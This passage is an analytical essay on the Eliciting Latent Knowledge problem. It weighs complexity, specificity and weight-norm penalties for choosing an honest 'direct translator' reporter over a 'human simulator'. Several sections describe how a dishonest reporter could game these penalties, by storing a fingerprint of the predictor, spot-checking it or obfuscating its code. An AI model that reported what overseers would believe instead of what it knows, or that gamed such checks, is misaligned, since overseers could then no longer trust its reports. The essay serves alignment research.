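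The humans in this world know nothing about cells. They have learned to recognize a short list of objects from the way the counts change:

| Object | Size | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active, on 3% of steps |
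| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns | Active, on 0.1% of steps |

Each of the lettered objects is really a precise pattern of cells. Object D fits the glider, a well-known five-cell pattern that shifts one cell diagonally every four steps. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for whatever the humans can't identify. The humans reason in the same way as the predictor, except that they use trajectories of objects instead of cells. They start from a prior that gives a low probability to objects that break the rules in the table, discard the object trajectories that don't fit the counts, and rescale the rest. (The published code for this step, `human_inference`, starts from `predictor_prior`. This looks like a slip for `human_prior`, which the code defines just above it and never uses.)

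Every question has the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" The direct translator answers in three steps:

1. It calls a function named `convert_pattern`, which returns the cell pattern for the object in the question.
2. It goes through the cell trajectories in the predictor's distribution and looks at each one at the time in question.
3. Wherever the pattern appears at the right location, it adds that trajectory's probability to the answer.

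The human simulator never looks for a cell pattern:

1. For each cell trajectory in the predictor's distribution, it works out the counts that humans would see.
2. It runs `human_inference` on those counts, which gives a distribution over object trajectories.
3. It adds up the probability of the object trajectories that have the object at that place and time, and weights the sum by the probability of the cell trajectory.

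Suppose a rare clump of cells, nothing like a glider, produces the same counts as a glider. The predictor's trajectories all contain the clump. The direct translator finds no glider in any of them, so it gives a probability of 0 that there is one. The human simulator gives the probability a person would give after seeing the counts, which is close to 1.

Christiano and colleagues then compare the lengths of the two programs. They assume that reading off the counts, checking whether a frame contains a pattern and checking whether an object trajectory contains an object all take little code. That leaves `convert_pattern` to compare with `human_inference`, whose only long part is the prior, which encodes the objects' behaviour.

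For objects as small as those in the table, neither program is clearly shorter. Storing the five lettered patterns cell by cell would take about a hundred bits, and the humans' six rates would take 60 bits at 10 bits each, not counting any sizes, speeds or behaviours. Christiano and colleagues argue that this changes as the objects get larger. The translator has to store every cell of each pattern, so its length grows linearly with the number of cells, while the humans' rules grow more slowly. If the diagonal mover filled a square of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, the translator would need 10⁸ bits for this object, at one bit per cell. The humans' entry would still record that it moves diagonally, and the number in the size column would take about 27 bits instead of 3.

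### How long a large pattern's description really is

The linear claim is true of a translator that stores its patterns cell by cell, but the shortest program that produces a pattern can be far shorter than the pattern. For example, a million-by-million checkerboard, with its trillion cells, can be described in one line. If a large pattern develops from a ten-by-ten starting square after a million steps, the translator can store the 100 cells, the rules of the game and the number of steps, which together take a few hundred bits.

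Most patterns have no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ ways to fill *n* cells and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one pattern in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than *k* bits. Fewer than one in a million, for example, can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If humans had names for patterns chosen at random, the linear claim would hold.

But humans name the things they meet. By a standard result in information theory, if a program with a random element produces a pattern with probability *p*, the pattern can be described in about log₂(1/*p*) bits plus the length of the program. In the humans' table, an Active region emits object E on one step in a thousand. Given a program that fills a region at random and runs the rules, picking out E takes about 10 bits, and picking out all five lettered objects takes about 32. The number of bits depends on how often an object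 arises, so one that appeared once in 10³⁰ steps would take about 100 bits whether it had 13 cells or 13 billion. If the world started from some special arrangement instead of random cells, the program would also have to include that arrangement, unless the reporter could use the predictor's prior.

A second way to shorten the translator is to define an object by what it does. For example, the translator could store an instruction to search through cell patterns, in order of size, for one that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and the search would find the glider. Christiano and colleagues consider the same shortcut for diamonds in one of their later strategies. If *m* patterns fit the definition and only one of them is right, the translator needs another log₂ *m* bits to specify which. The translator's entry for the object should then be not much longer than the humans' own, unless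 *m* is enormous. The definition has to refer to cells. If it referred only to the counts people see, it would also fit every clump that produces the same counts, and the translator would make the simulator's mistakes.

Both shortcuts need more computation than the builder has available. A search through patterns in a ten-by-ten square has to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and enumerating everything that a random region might produce is no easier. Gradient descent also would not find a reporter that runs such a search. A reporter that answers quickly probably has to store its patterns at close to their full length.

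The appendix therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn in its complexity analysis. For reporters with limited running time, large objects can make honest translation longer to describe than simulation. If description length ignores running time, the Game of Life doesn't show this for objects that people learn about by meeting them. A convincing example based on description length alone would need human concepts that correspond to long, irregular patterns with no short definition by origin or behaviour. Christiano and colleagues worry most about tangled predictors, which might provide such cases, but they give no worked example.

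### Why narrow reporters fail too

Christiano and colleagues claim that the counterexample also applies to narrow reporters. A narrow translator's length depends on how the predictor represents the one concept it needs, and a large enough mismatch can make the translator arbitrarily long. In the Game of Life, a reporter that answers questions only about object D needs only D's pattern, but that pattern alone could take 10⁸ bits to store.

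The less of the translation different questions share, the more narrowness delays the crossover. Suppose the general translator's length is 1% of the predictor's, split evenly between 250,000 separate concepts. The translator for one concept then takes 4 × 10⁻⁸ × *N* bits. If the narrow simulator still needs the whole human model, the crossover moves from 10¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. If it needs only 10⁵ bits, the crossover moves to 2.5 × 10¹².

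In the layered example, counting people and locating a diamond both require the rules that lead from fields to atoms, molecules and bodies. If such shared rules make up half of the general translator, a narrow translator must still contain them and so takes at least 0.5% of *N*. The crossover against a 10⁸-bit simulator is then at 2 × 10¹⁰, only twice as far away as for the general reporter. Against a 10⁵-bit simulator it is at 2 × 10⁷, 500 times closer than for the general reporter. Narrowing the question would then make the problem worse, because it shortens the simulation much more than the translation.

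As the narrow translator grows, the developers can also no longer use the heavy penalty that made narrow reporters attractive. At λ = 0.001, a constant answer, with its loss of 0.5, has a lower total score than any translator longer than about 500 bits. In the evenly divided case the translator reaches that length at about *N* = 1.25 × 10¹⁰, long before it is longer than the simulator. The developers would at least notice this failure, since a reporter that always gives the same answer does badly on the training questions, and they would respond by lowering λ. With a 10⁵-bit translator, λ has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and at that value a short patch that copies a human mistake can again reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. A patch that copies the mistakes on 0.1% of the questions would do this if it took fewer than 200 bits, whereas the limit was one bit when λ was 0.001.

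Without trustworthy narrow reporters, the plan to check a general reporter against them also fails. A narrow human simulator would agree with a general one whenever both modeled the human the same way, so their agreement would not be evidence of honesty.

### Whether the predictor's complexity bounds the reporter's

It seems strange that reading a predictor's knowledge could require more complexity than the predictor itself has. Christiano discussed this with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who had written a post about the computational difficulty of the problem. Demski argued that if the correct translation can take arbitrarily much computation, eliciting latent knowledge is intractable, and that anyone who hopes for a solution has to argue that the translation can't take that much.

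Christiano replied that he was not convinced this followed. ARC argued that direct translation could be arbitrarily complex, but did not think it could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. So he could still hope that learning the two together would not be much harder than learning the predictor alone. When Demski asked what the claim meant mathematically, Christiano said that the reporter's computation might have no fixed limit but never exceed a small share of the predictor's, such as 0.1%.

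His reason came from how ARC uses the word "knowledge". If a predictor knows only what it uses to achieve a low loss, then the reporter might need no more computation than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. He offered this as a hope, without proof. The argument also depends on an informal definition that ARC wants to improve. A predictor might use the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without ever working out whether the diamond is inside the vault, and the reporter would have to do that step. The step is trivial here, but people can ask about consequences that take much more work to derive.

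Even if Christiano's bound holds, the complexity penalty could still favor a simulator over the honest reporter. An honest reporter with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity will exceed any fixed level of complexity once the predictor is large enough. In the units of the earlier example, it would pass 10⁸ when the predictor reached 10¹¹. The honest reporter would add only a thousandth to the complexity of the whole system, but a simulator could still be simpler. The bound addresses the worry that an honest reporter would be too complex to be practical, but the penalty requires the honest reporter to be the simplest one.

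The exchange was also about computation, whereas the crossover argument is about description length, and the two can grow at very different rates. If the SmartVault's predictor tracks a thousand times as many points in space, the direct translator's search for the diamond takes a thousand times as long, but its code stays almost the same length. A reporter that looks up its answers in a long table takes many bits to write down but very little time to run. So even a firm limit on the honest reporter's computation would not, without further argument, limit its description length.

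## The case for charging for predictor and reporter together

The crossover argument compares the lengths of two reporters and ignores the predictor, because the predictor is the same in both cases. Christiano and colleagues propose rescuing the penalty by counting the predictor's length too. A correct translator contains information about the predictor, so describing the predictor takes fewer extra bits once the translator is given. The total for predictor plus translator could therefore be smaller than the total for predictor plus human simulator, even if the translator is much longer than the human simulator.

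The earlier translator detects a diamond by testing whether two of the predictor's nodes are equal. People know that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there in a minute. If the translation is right, the predictor's probabilities must make those two nodes likely to stay equal, and most ways of filling in the probabilities would not. If one way in a thousand does, this knowledge shortens the predictor's description by about 10 bits. Everything else people know about diamonds narrows the choice further.

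The human simulator constrains the choice of predictor far less than the direct translator does. It reads only the footage and the actions, so developers could change almost everything else in the predictor and still get sensible answers.

The saving depends on knowing what people believe, but neither description has to include this, because people judge the answers during training.

### Christiano's two heads

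Christiano had counted complexity the same way earlier in 2021, to address the risk that a dishonest reporter would reuse the model's own knowledge of people. He proposed training one model with two output heads, an honest head and a mimicry head that predicts the human's answer, and choosing its parameters in two stages. The first stage sets both heads and part of the model of the world, but not the part that determines how people answer questions. The second stage sets the remaining parameters, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions.

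In his illustration, the model of the world takes a trillion bits, the honest head 10,000 and the mimicry head 1,000. An ordinary preference for short descriptions favours mimicry by 9,000 bits. The two-stage scheme includes both heads, which take 11,000 bits together. But if the first stage doesn't specify how people use words, only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible humans would use them exactly as the honest head does. Requiring the heads to agree therefore shortens the second stage by 10,000 bits, and the total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for mimicry alone.

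This scheme can produce a tie at best. A model can always make its heads agree by making one a copy of the other, so the condition can't save more complexity than the honest head adds. Christiano wanted to break the tie with a second, more careful labelling process that would catch some of the first one's mistakes. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote of the whole algorithm, "I don't think I succeeded", though he was reasonably optimistic that some approach would.

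Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, looked for ways to break it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He treats the agreement condition as a general tool for saving bits, which a dishonest model can use too. Such a model could replace the agreement check with a check that one part of each training input is predictable from another part. Very few models of the world would pass, so the prediction check might save most of the bits needed to describe the world, including the facts about language. An honest model could impose both checks, but it can save the bits for language only once. If the prediction check has already saved them, the agreement check saves no further bits to offset those the honest head adds.

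Hubinger tried to fix this by checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data, since a model can't easily tell which inputs are real without a full model of the world. But people give wrong answers to many possible questions, so the check needs a test of whether a human would understand the question. A model can defeat this test by specifying a human who understands nothing. The agreement check then never applies and saves no complexity. He considers this problem essentially fatal to the second version, as the prediction check was to the first. One possible solution is to drop the human from the test and check agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone can find a simple rule for identifying those facts.

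He also describes a subtler failure, in which the second stage chooses humans who make the world easier to describe. For example, if people never chose to live for a million years, the model would not need to specify what they do at that age. The training data would not contradict this, because nobody in it is that old.

### The specificity penalty

Christiano and colleagues reuse the structure of the two-head algorithm to handle a predictor whose concepts are far from human ones. They would penalize a reporter for working well with many different predictors. A human simulator works well with many of them, while a direct translator gives gibberish once the nodes it reads change meaning. In its simplest form, the penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors the reporter works with.

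Nobody can count these predictors directly. The pseudocode therefore measures how hard it is to find a simple one:

1. Start with a copy of the real predictor, and treat it as a candidate that training may change.
2. Give the candidate some real earlier footage and a sequence of actions, and let it generate a state and the later footage. This later footage is imaginary and need not match anything that happened.
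3. Have a human ask a question about the imaginary footage. The reporter answers from the candidate's state, and the human scores the answer. The average loss, *C*, measures how inconsistent the candidate is with the reporter.
4. Use gradient descent to change the candidate until the sum of *C* and the candidate's own complexity is as low as possible. The result is the alternative predictor.

Write *J*(*P*) for the sum of inconsistency and complexity for the real predictor *P*, and *J*(*A*) for the same sum for the alternative *A*. The penalty on a reporter *R* is

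*J*(*P*) − *J*(*A*) + *K*(*R*)

where *K*(*R*) is the reporter's complexity, as before. The difference *J*(*P*) − *J*(*A*) is the part of the predictor's complexity that the reporter leaves unexplained. If the real predictor is fully consistent with the reporter, *J*(*P*) is just the predictor's length, which is the same for every reporter. The comparison between reporters then depends only on *K*(*R*) − *J*(*A*), and *J*(*A*) is the number of bits that the reporter saves.

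*J*(*A*) can't exceed the predictor's length, because the search starts from the real predictor and only moves to something with a lower sum. So no reporter can save more bits than the predictor contains.

Suppose the predictor takes 10¹¹ bits to describe, a translator takes 10⁹, and a human simulator takes 10⁸. The translator saves 9.5 × 10⁸ of the predictor's bits, and the simulator saves none.

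| Reporter | Its length | Bits saved | Net charge | Total with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10⁹ | 9.5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁷ | 10¹¹ + 5 × 10⁷ |
| Human simulator | 10⁸ | 0 | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ + 10⁸ |

The plain complexity penalty would choose the simulator by a wide margin. The combined penalty chooses the translator, but only because the translator is assumed to recover 95% of its length. With these lengths, the translator has to save at least 9 × 10⁸ bits more than the simulator does, so recovering 89% would not be enough. Christiano and colleagues argue that a translator should save a lot, but they don't estimate the fraction. The 95% figure is used here to show the mechanism.

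### Why the weight must be 1

Developers can still choose λ, the weight on the whole penalty, but each saved bit must offset exactly one bit of the reporter's length. Christiano and colleagues state this requirement in their practical suggestions, and the example shows why it is needed.

If each saved bit had a weight of only 0.9, the translator's net charge would be 10⁹ − 8.55 × 10⁸, or 1.45 × 10⁸, and the simulator would have the lower charge. If the weight were 1.1, any reporter could lower its charge by storing a piece of the predictor and answering nonsense when the piece didn't match, because every stored bit would add 1 to the charge and subtract 1.1. For a predictor of 10¹¹ bits, a full copy would lower the charge by 10¹⁰, which is 200 times the gap between the two reporters in the table. Honest and dishonest reporters would both get their lowest charge by storing the whole predictor.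 Copying leaves the charge unchanged only at a weight of 1, where the sum is the length of a joint description of predictor and reporter.

Developers could not count bits directly in a neural network, so the pseudocode again penalizes squared parameters, now for both the predictor and the reporter. But a squared parameter in one network may not be worth the same number of bits as one in the other, so a penalty weight of 1 in the code could in effect be 0.9.

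### Keeping the search honest

The penalty credits a reporter when the search fails to find a simple alternative predictor. The search can fail because no such predictor exists or because it missed one. The reporter gets credit either way, so it can gain credit by making the search harder.

Suppose a human simulator stores a 256-bit fingerprint of the real predictor's parameters and answers nonsense whenever the fingerprint doesn't match. About one predictor in 2²⁵⁶ would match, so the simulator provides only 256 bits of information about the predictor. But a small change to the parameters changes the whole fingerprint, so the gradient doesn't indicate which direction leads to another match. If inconsistent answers are penalized heavily enough, the search stays at the real predictor, and the simulator gets credit for all 10¹¹ bits.

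Christiano and colleagues foresee this kind of gaming. They also want to avoid running a fresh search at every training step, which would take a lot of compute, so they would train the alternative alongside the real predictor and reuse it between steps. They suggest that a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter compresses each step of gradient descent, rather than the finished predictor, but they don't say how to measure this.

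A second weakness is in what counts as consistent. The simplest predictor that gets sensible answers from the translator may be one in which nothing ever happens. The vault is always empty, the footage always shows this, and the translator correctly reports that there is no diamond. A human who judges one answer at a time would find nothing wrong, so the alternative is very short and the translator saves almost nothing. The two-head scheme fails in a similar way when it predicts that humans never live to a great age. In both cases, training removes the events that would have been hard to describe.

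The remedy is to check probabilities across many cases as well as single answers. People have rough expectations about how often thefts succeed, or how likely a block is to stay where it was, and a predictor in which nothing happens gives very wrong probabilities for these events. Christiano and colleagues think the penalty needs some such check to work, but they say it is very unclear how to define one in general, because people's expectations contain errors and the result depends on which cases developers sample. They postpone the problem because they don't know how to turn even a perfect check into an algorithm.

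The size of the savings depends heavily on the check, though, because nothing else rules out alternative predictors. If the check is weak, the translator doesn't save enough to offset its own length. A strong check counts against honesty if the honest reporter can't pass it because the people who set it are wrong about the world.

### Simulators that check the predictor

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a dishonest reporter looks even more specific to the predictor than the translator does. The reporter stores a description of the real predictor and, before each answer, checks one randomly chosen detail of the predictor against it. If the detail matches, the reporter answers as the human simulator would, and otherwise it answers nonsense. With any other predictor its answers would eventually be inconsistent, so it works with exactly one predictor and gets the most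 credit possible.

The check takes almost no running time, so if the developers charged for computation instead of length, this reporter would get the full credit with almost no added charge. A charge for length counts every bit it stores. In the example, a simulator with a complete copy of the predictor takes 10⁸ + 10¹¹ bits and saves 10¹¹, so its net charge is 10⁸, the same as without the copy. The translator's 5 × 10⁷ is still lower. A partial copy doesn't help either, because each stored bit rules out at most half of the remaining predictors, so it saves at most one bit.

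The spot check alone doesn't defeat the combined penalty if the weight is 1 and nobody manipulates the search. But it does mean that specificity can't replace complexity, because a reporter's working with only one predictor is no evidence that it translates. The translator's only remaining advantage is that the same bits help specify both it and the predictor.

In its 2022 prize contest, ARC received two proposals aimed at the spot-checking simulator. Deleting the check is a small edit that turns it into an ordinary simulator, which works with many predictors, so the proposals would also penalize a reporter if a small change could make it work widely. The counterexample is a simulator whose code is so scrambled that nobody can find the check to delete it. Cryptographers call this scrambling obfuscation and, as ARC points out, widely believe that a very strong form of it is possible, though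 simpler forms would be enough here. Adapting the scrambled reporter to another predictor would then be as hard as learning to simulate a human from scratch.

Obfuscation makes a program longer and slower, so this counterexample works only if the simulator's charge is far below the translator's. If the translator's net charge were 9.9 × 10⁸ and the simulator's 10⁸, scrambling could make the simulator more than nine times as long and it would still win. If the charges were close, the scrambled simulator might lose. Gradient descent also probably wouldn't find an obfuscated program, but under ARC's worst-case standard the builder can't simply hope that it won't.

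### Predictors with few rules

The stronger counterexample is a predictor with too few bits to offset the translator's complexity. Suppose the predictor takes 10⁷ bits and the two reporters are unchanged.

| Reporter | Its length | Bits saved | Net charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, at best | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁸ |
| Human simulator | 10⁸ | 0 | 10⁸ |
| Human simulator with a full copy and spot checks | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |

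Even if the translator made the whole predictor redundant, the combined description would shrink by only 1% of the translator's length. In general, penalizing the combined length can favor the translator only if the predictor is longer than the difference in length between the two reporters, which is 9 × 10⁸ bits here.

A predictor can be this short and still be large in the sense the crossover argument requires. Its Bayes net may have an enormous number of nodes and arrows that all follow the same few rules, as the cells do in the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues give the example of low-level physics, where one set of laws governs very many atoms. A neural network would need heavy weight sharing to have this structure, using the same parameters in many different parts of its computation.

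Christiano hopes that an honest reporter needs only a small share of the predictor's computation. The same may not hold for description length, because a short set of rules can produce a huge computation. If it did hold, the predictor would always be long enough to offset the reporter's length.

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues say the reporter typically seems to be much less complex than the predictor, and they see significant promise in the penalty when it is. That seems right for a network that has absorbed many separate facts about the world. The counterexample is enough to make the penalty fail the worst-case test, but it involves an unusual predictor, one that has compressed nearly everything it knows into general laws.

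### The reply from initial conditions

A physics predictor may not be short, because the laws of motion don't specify what is in the room. To forecast footage of the SmartVault, the predictor also needs a probability distribution over starting states that gives reasonable probability to arrangements of atoms that make up walls, diamonds and people. Christiano and colleagues accept that this distribution must be quite complex, because it includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology. The translator could then save bits from a much longer description than the 10⁷ bits of physical law.

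They answer that the bits about people don't help the translator overtake the simulator. Both reporters completely determine how a human answers questions, so both make the same part of the predictor redundant. Suppose that part takes 10⁸ bits. The translator's net charge falls from 9.9 × 10⁸ to 8.9 × 10⁸ and the simulator's falls from 10⁸ to 0. The gap is still 8.9 × 10⁸, and the translator has to close it by saving bits on the rest of the predictor.

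The rest may not be small, because starting states also have to specify how buildings are laid out, what vaults contain and how tools behave. A translator that says which atoms make up a steel shutter seems to give more information about these than a simulator of someone watching a video. But people's expectations about shutters also constrain the footage, and a check on probabilities would credit the simulator for this. How much of the world a translator explains beyond what its footage explains is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues don't think the reply rescues the penalty, but they say this isn't completely settled.

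Christiano and colleagues also mention in a footnote that a predictor might not store a description of people. It could start from much simpler conditions in which humans evolve, or from a learning procedure that produces them. Its description would then be short again, and the reply from initial conditions would fail. Such a predictor seems unlikely to be a threat in practice, because it would need an enormous amount of computation for each forecast. They think their ideas for predictors that run a learning process might cover this case.

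### Filling in the reporter by consistency

If the predictor is very short, it is odd for the translator to be long, because the predictor's rules and a few facts that identify a diamond should be enough, at least in principle, to work out the atomic pattern for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest compressing the reporter as well. The developers would train only part of it to answer questions and fill in the rest with whatever makes the whole consistent with what people know. They would choose the trained part by how well the completed reporter answers.

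Their example, which they call unrealistic, is a predictor that reasons about quarks. The trained part of the reporter stores only the facts that a diamond is some unspecified arrangement of quarks, is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. An inner search then goes through a specified family of functions of the predictor's state and finds one that fits these facts. The reporter doesn't have to store the many other things people know about diamonds. If the search has found the right function, those facts will also come out true, which is evidence that the function is right.

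In the running example, a 10⁹-bit translator for 250,000 concepts uses 4,000 bits for each. If 200 bits of facts were enough to identify each concept, the trained part would need 5 × 10⁷ bits, half the length of the human simulator. The translator would then be shorter than the human simulator without any savings on the predictor, as long as describing the family took less than another 5 × 10⁷ bits.

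In the Game of Life, a reporter that used a short definition would have to run a long search every time it answered. Under this proposal, the search happens once, before the reporter sees any particular situation. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe the proposal as a change to the reporter's architecture that lets it do a very long computation in advance. But a search as large as the one in the Game of Life would be infeasible even once, so the proposal needs concepts that gradient descent can find step by step from partial matches.

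The family of functions is a harder problem. "Whatever would make a person watching the footage believe there is a diamond" is also a function of the predictor's state. A human judge would also find it rare, hard and sparkly. It fits everything else people know about diamonds, because it works by finding a story that does, so adding more facts about diamonds would not exclude it. If the family includes this function, the inner search can return the human simulator.

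The description of the family therefore has to exclude simulators and admit translators, without listing the translators. Excluding functions that read the footage directly would not be enough, because a function could work out the footage from earlier nodes. Christiano and colleagues consider replacing the family with a learned preference over functions, which would penalize simulators without ruling them out. This preference would still have to distinguish simulators from translators.

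The proposal's advantage is that machine learning could search for the family, whereas every other penalty in their report is an attempt to write one down by hand. They think this is worth doing if nothing better turns up. But they don't know whether a simple enough family exists, and they say that using a learning algorithm to search for it gives little reassurance that it does.

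## Whether the choice of complexity measure changes the outcome

The comparisons so far have measured a reporter's complexity by the number of bits in its shortest description. No algorithm can compute that number in general, so developers would have to penalize something they can measure, such as the size of the weights. Christiano and colleagues expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially every complexity penalty. Their argument works against any measure under which the human simulator's complexity stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the direct translator's complexity grows without limit.

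Changing the language in which developers write descriptions doesn't remove either property. A program written in one general-purpose language runs in another with an interpreter added, so switching languages changes any length by at most the length of an interpreter. A language with a built-in command for "what a person would conclude from this footage" would make the simulator very short, but its interpreter would have to contain the human model. If the interpreters take 10⁶ bits, the switch can reverse the ranking of two reporters of nearly equal length and move the crossover a little, but a translator that grows forever will still become longer than a simulator that doesn't. The measures that developers can compute differ from description length by more than a constant, so each of them needs its own check.

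### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which has roughly the same effect as adding the squared L2 norm to the loss. Networks that compute the same function can have different norms. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Someone could therefore multiply all the weights and biases going into a hidden layer of ReLU units by 10, divide the weights coming out of it by 10, and get exactly the same answers. If the squares on each side of the layer originally summed to 100, the penalty would rise from 200 to 10,001.

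Training with the penalty reverses this kind of rescaling, because the sum of squared weights is lowest when the two sides are equal. The relevant measure is therefore the smallest norm of any network that computes the function. But a reporter can't rescale its inputs, the predictor's activations. Suppose the activations that encode the footage vary by about 1, and those that encode the diamond's position vary by about 0.01. The translator then needs input weights 100 times as large to get a signal of the same strength, which makes their squares 10,000 times as large. Developers should at least rescale the activations before they train the reporter, or the scale of the activations could determine which reporter training selects.

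The smallest weight norm is closely related to description length in some networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proves that, as *K* grows, the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute the function approaches δ² × *K*/log₂ *K*. The logarithm appears because each nonzero weight holds only a few bits in its value, but its position in a large network holds about log₂ *K* more.

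If the formula held exactly at the sizes in the earlier example, the 10⁸-bit simulator would need a squared norm of 3.8 million (in units of δ²) and the 10⁷-bit translator would need 430,000. The translator's advantage would shrink from a factor of 10 to about 9. A translator of 10¹⁰ bits would need 301 million, 80 times the simulator's norm instead of 100. Since *K*/log₂ *K* rises with *K*, the ranking and the crossover stay the same, except perhaps when the two reporters are nearly tied. This supports Christiano and colleagues' claim about weight decay.

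A difficulty from the Game of Life also applies here. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the network with the smallest norm may find its cell patterns through an enormous search. Musat's theorem covers only the global optimum and doesn't describe what training finds.

The result is different for ordinary networks, which pass their input through each layer once. Musat cites a 2025 theorem by Jacot that gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm of such a network in terms of the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the same function. A circuit needs separate gates for every step of a computation. Weight decay on an ordinary network therefore penalizes a reporter for the computation it does as well as the information it stores, so the architecture can determine which reporter receives the smaller penalty.

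### Small weights can still be complicated

Experiments on small networks show that weight decay can favour the wrong solution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that already solved a task perfectly and checked which penalties kept the solution. Each task was to predict the next symbol in an artificial language, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. They compared the L2 penalty, the L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and a penalty on description length, which they computed by writing each weight as a fraction. Under this code, 1/10 is simpler than the smaller weight 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000.

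When a genetic algorithm could change both the weights and the structure of the networks, the L2 penalty produced networks with test loss 21% above the optimum on two tasks, nested brackets of two kinds and a toy fragment of English. With the description-length penalty, the gap was 2% on both. Most of the excess loss came from changes in structure. When the algorithm could change only the weights, the gaps for L1 and L2 were at most 1.2% on the three simplest tasks.

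These results don't contradict Musat's theorem, which assumes weights of fixed precision and applies to very complex functions. Abudy and colleagues allowed weights to be arbitrary fractions, and their perfect networks took between 113 and 967 bits. They note that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. A human simulator could store its model of people the same way and so avoid a penalty on the size or number of its weights.

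The description-length penalty also made mistakes. On the bracket task, it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with a slightly worse one of 327 bits. On the English fragment, it selected a 414-bit network that gave zero probability to a symbol that could legitimately come next. The vault's planner would exploit a short reporter that is wrong only in rare cases. Abudy and colleagues also could not train with this penalty by gradient descent, because it isn't differentiable. Christiano and colleagues' proposal relies on gradient descent, so developers would need a smooth approximation of the penalty.

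### Parameter count, rank and sparsity

In practice, a reporter is usually a probe, a small model trained to read some property from another model's activations. A linear probe on 4,096 activations compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it has 4,097 parameters, or 65,552 bits at 16 bits per parameter. Adding a hidden layer of 512 units raises this to 2,098,177 parameters, or about 34 million bits.

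The parameter count depends only on the architecture, so penalizing it doesn't favor either of two reporters that fit in the same architecture. It only limits the reporter's size. Neither probe could store the 10⁸-bit human simulator, and the linear probe couldn't store even a 10⁵-bit simulator for a single question. But if the predictor already computes what a person would believe and keeps the result in its activations, a linear probe can read out that result and act as a human simulator despite the size limit.

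The true description of a probe can also be far shorter than its parameter count suggests:

| How the code specifies the linear probe | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 4,097 parameters at 16 bits | 65,552 |
| All 4,097 parameters at 4 bits | 16,388 |
| 20 nonzero weights, with 12 bits for each position and 16 for each value, plus the threshold | 576 |
| The difference between the predictor's activations on two stored 25-character sentences, plus the threshold | 416 |

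The last two rows work only for some probes, and the last also requires a code that can run the predictor. If the larger probe computed the same function as the linear one, its shortest description would be the same length, but a developer who compared parameter counts would consider it 512 times as complex.

Rank counts the independent directions that a matrix reads from its input. The first layer of the larger probe is a matrix of 4,096 by 512 weights. If it had rank 8, developers could specify it with 8 × (4,096 + 512) = 36,864 numbers instead of 2,097,152. An honest linear probe for a single question has rank 1, the lowest rank a useful probe can have. Among general reporters, the simulator reads only the directions that encode the footage and the actions, while the translator reads the directions that encode all the human concepts. A penalty on rank would therefore favour the simulator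 whenever the concepts need more directions, even if each concept is simple.

Sparsity, the number of nonzero weights, is closer to description length, but the number of bits per nonzero weight depends on the size of the network. Specifying which 1,000 of 2,097,152 weights are nonzero takes at least 11,000 bits, even if they all have the same value, and it takes more in a larger network. A wider reporter can therefore store more information with the same number of nonzero weights. The positions of those weights are well suited to storing the translator's pointers to particular nodes in the predictor, but the simulator can also store its list of arrows between nodes this way.

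### Why a two-part code sets λ to 1/*n*

The rule mentioned earlier, which sets λ to 1 divided by the number of labelled questions, comes from a two-part code. The sender first describes the reporter, using *K*(*R*) bits, and then transmits the information that the receiver needs to recover each label from the reporter's answers. If the reporter gives the correct label a probability of *p*, that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is also its log loss. For *n* questions with an average loss of *L*(*R*), the whole message takes

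*K*(*R*) + *n* × *L*(*R*) bits.

Dividing the total by *n* doesn't change which reporter minimizes it, and it gives *L*(*R*) + *K*(*R*)/*n*, the penalized objective with λ = 1/*n*. If the training code measures the loss with natural logarithms, as most code does, the equivalent λ is about 0.69/*n*. Any other λ weights the bits that describe the reporter differently from the bits that describe the labels.

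This rule makes λ depend on the amount of data, so developers can no longer raise λ just because they want a simpler reporter. But a crude count of bits can badly distort the choice of reporter. Sending 10,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 10,000 bits, so a linear probe that takes 65,552 bits could not reduce the total number of bits, even if it answered every question correctly. The penalty would instead select a reporter that always gives the same answer.

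The code doesn't have to store 16 bits per parameter, because 10,000 questions are too few to justify that much precision. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that if *d* parameters all affect the answers to *n* questions independently, the best two-part code uses about (*d*/2) × log₂ *n* bits for them, plus an amount that stays bounded as *n* grows. For the linear probe, the first term comes to about 27,000 bits at 10,000 questions, which is still too many, and about 61,000 bits at a billion.

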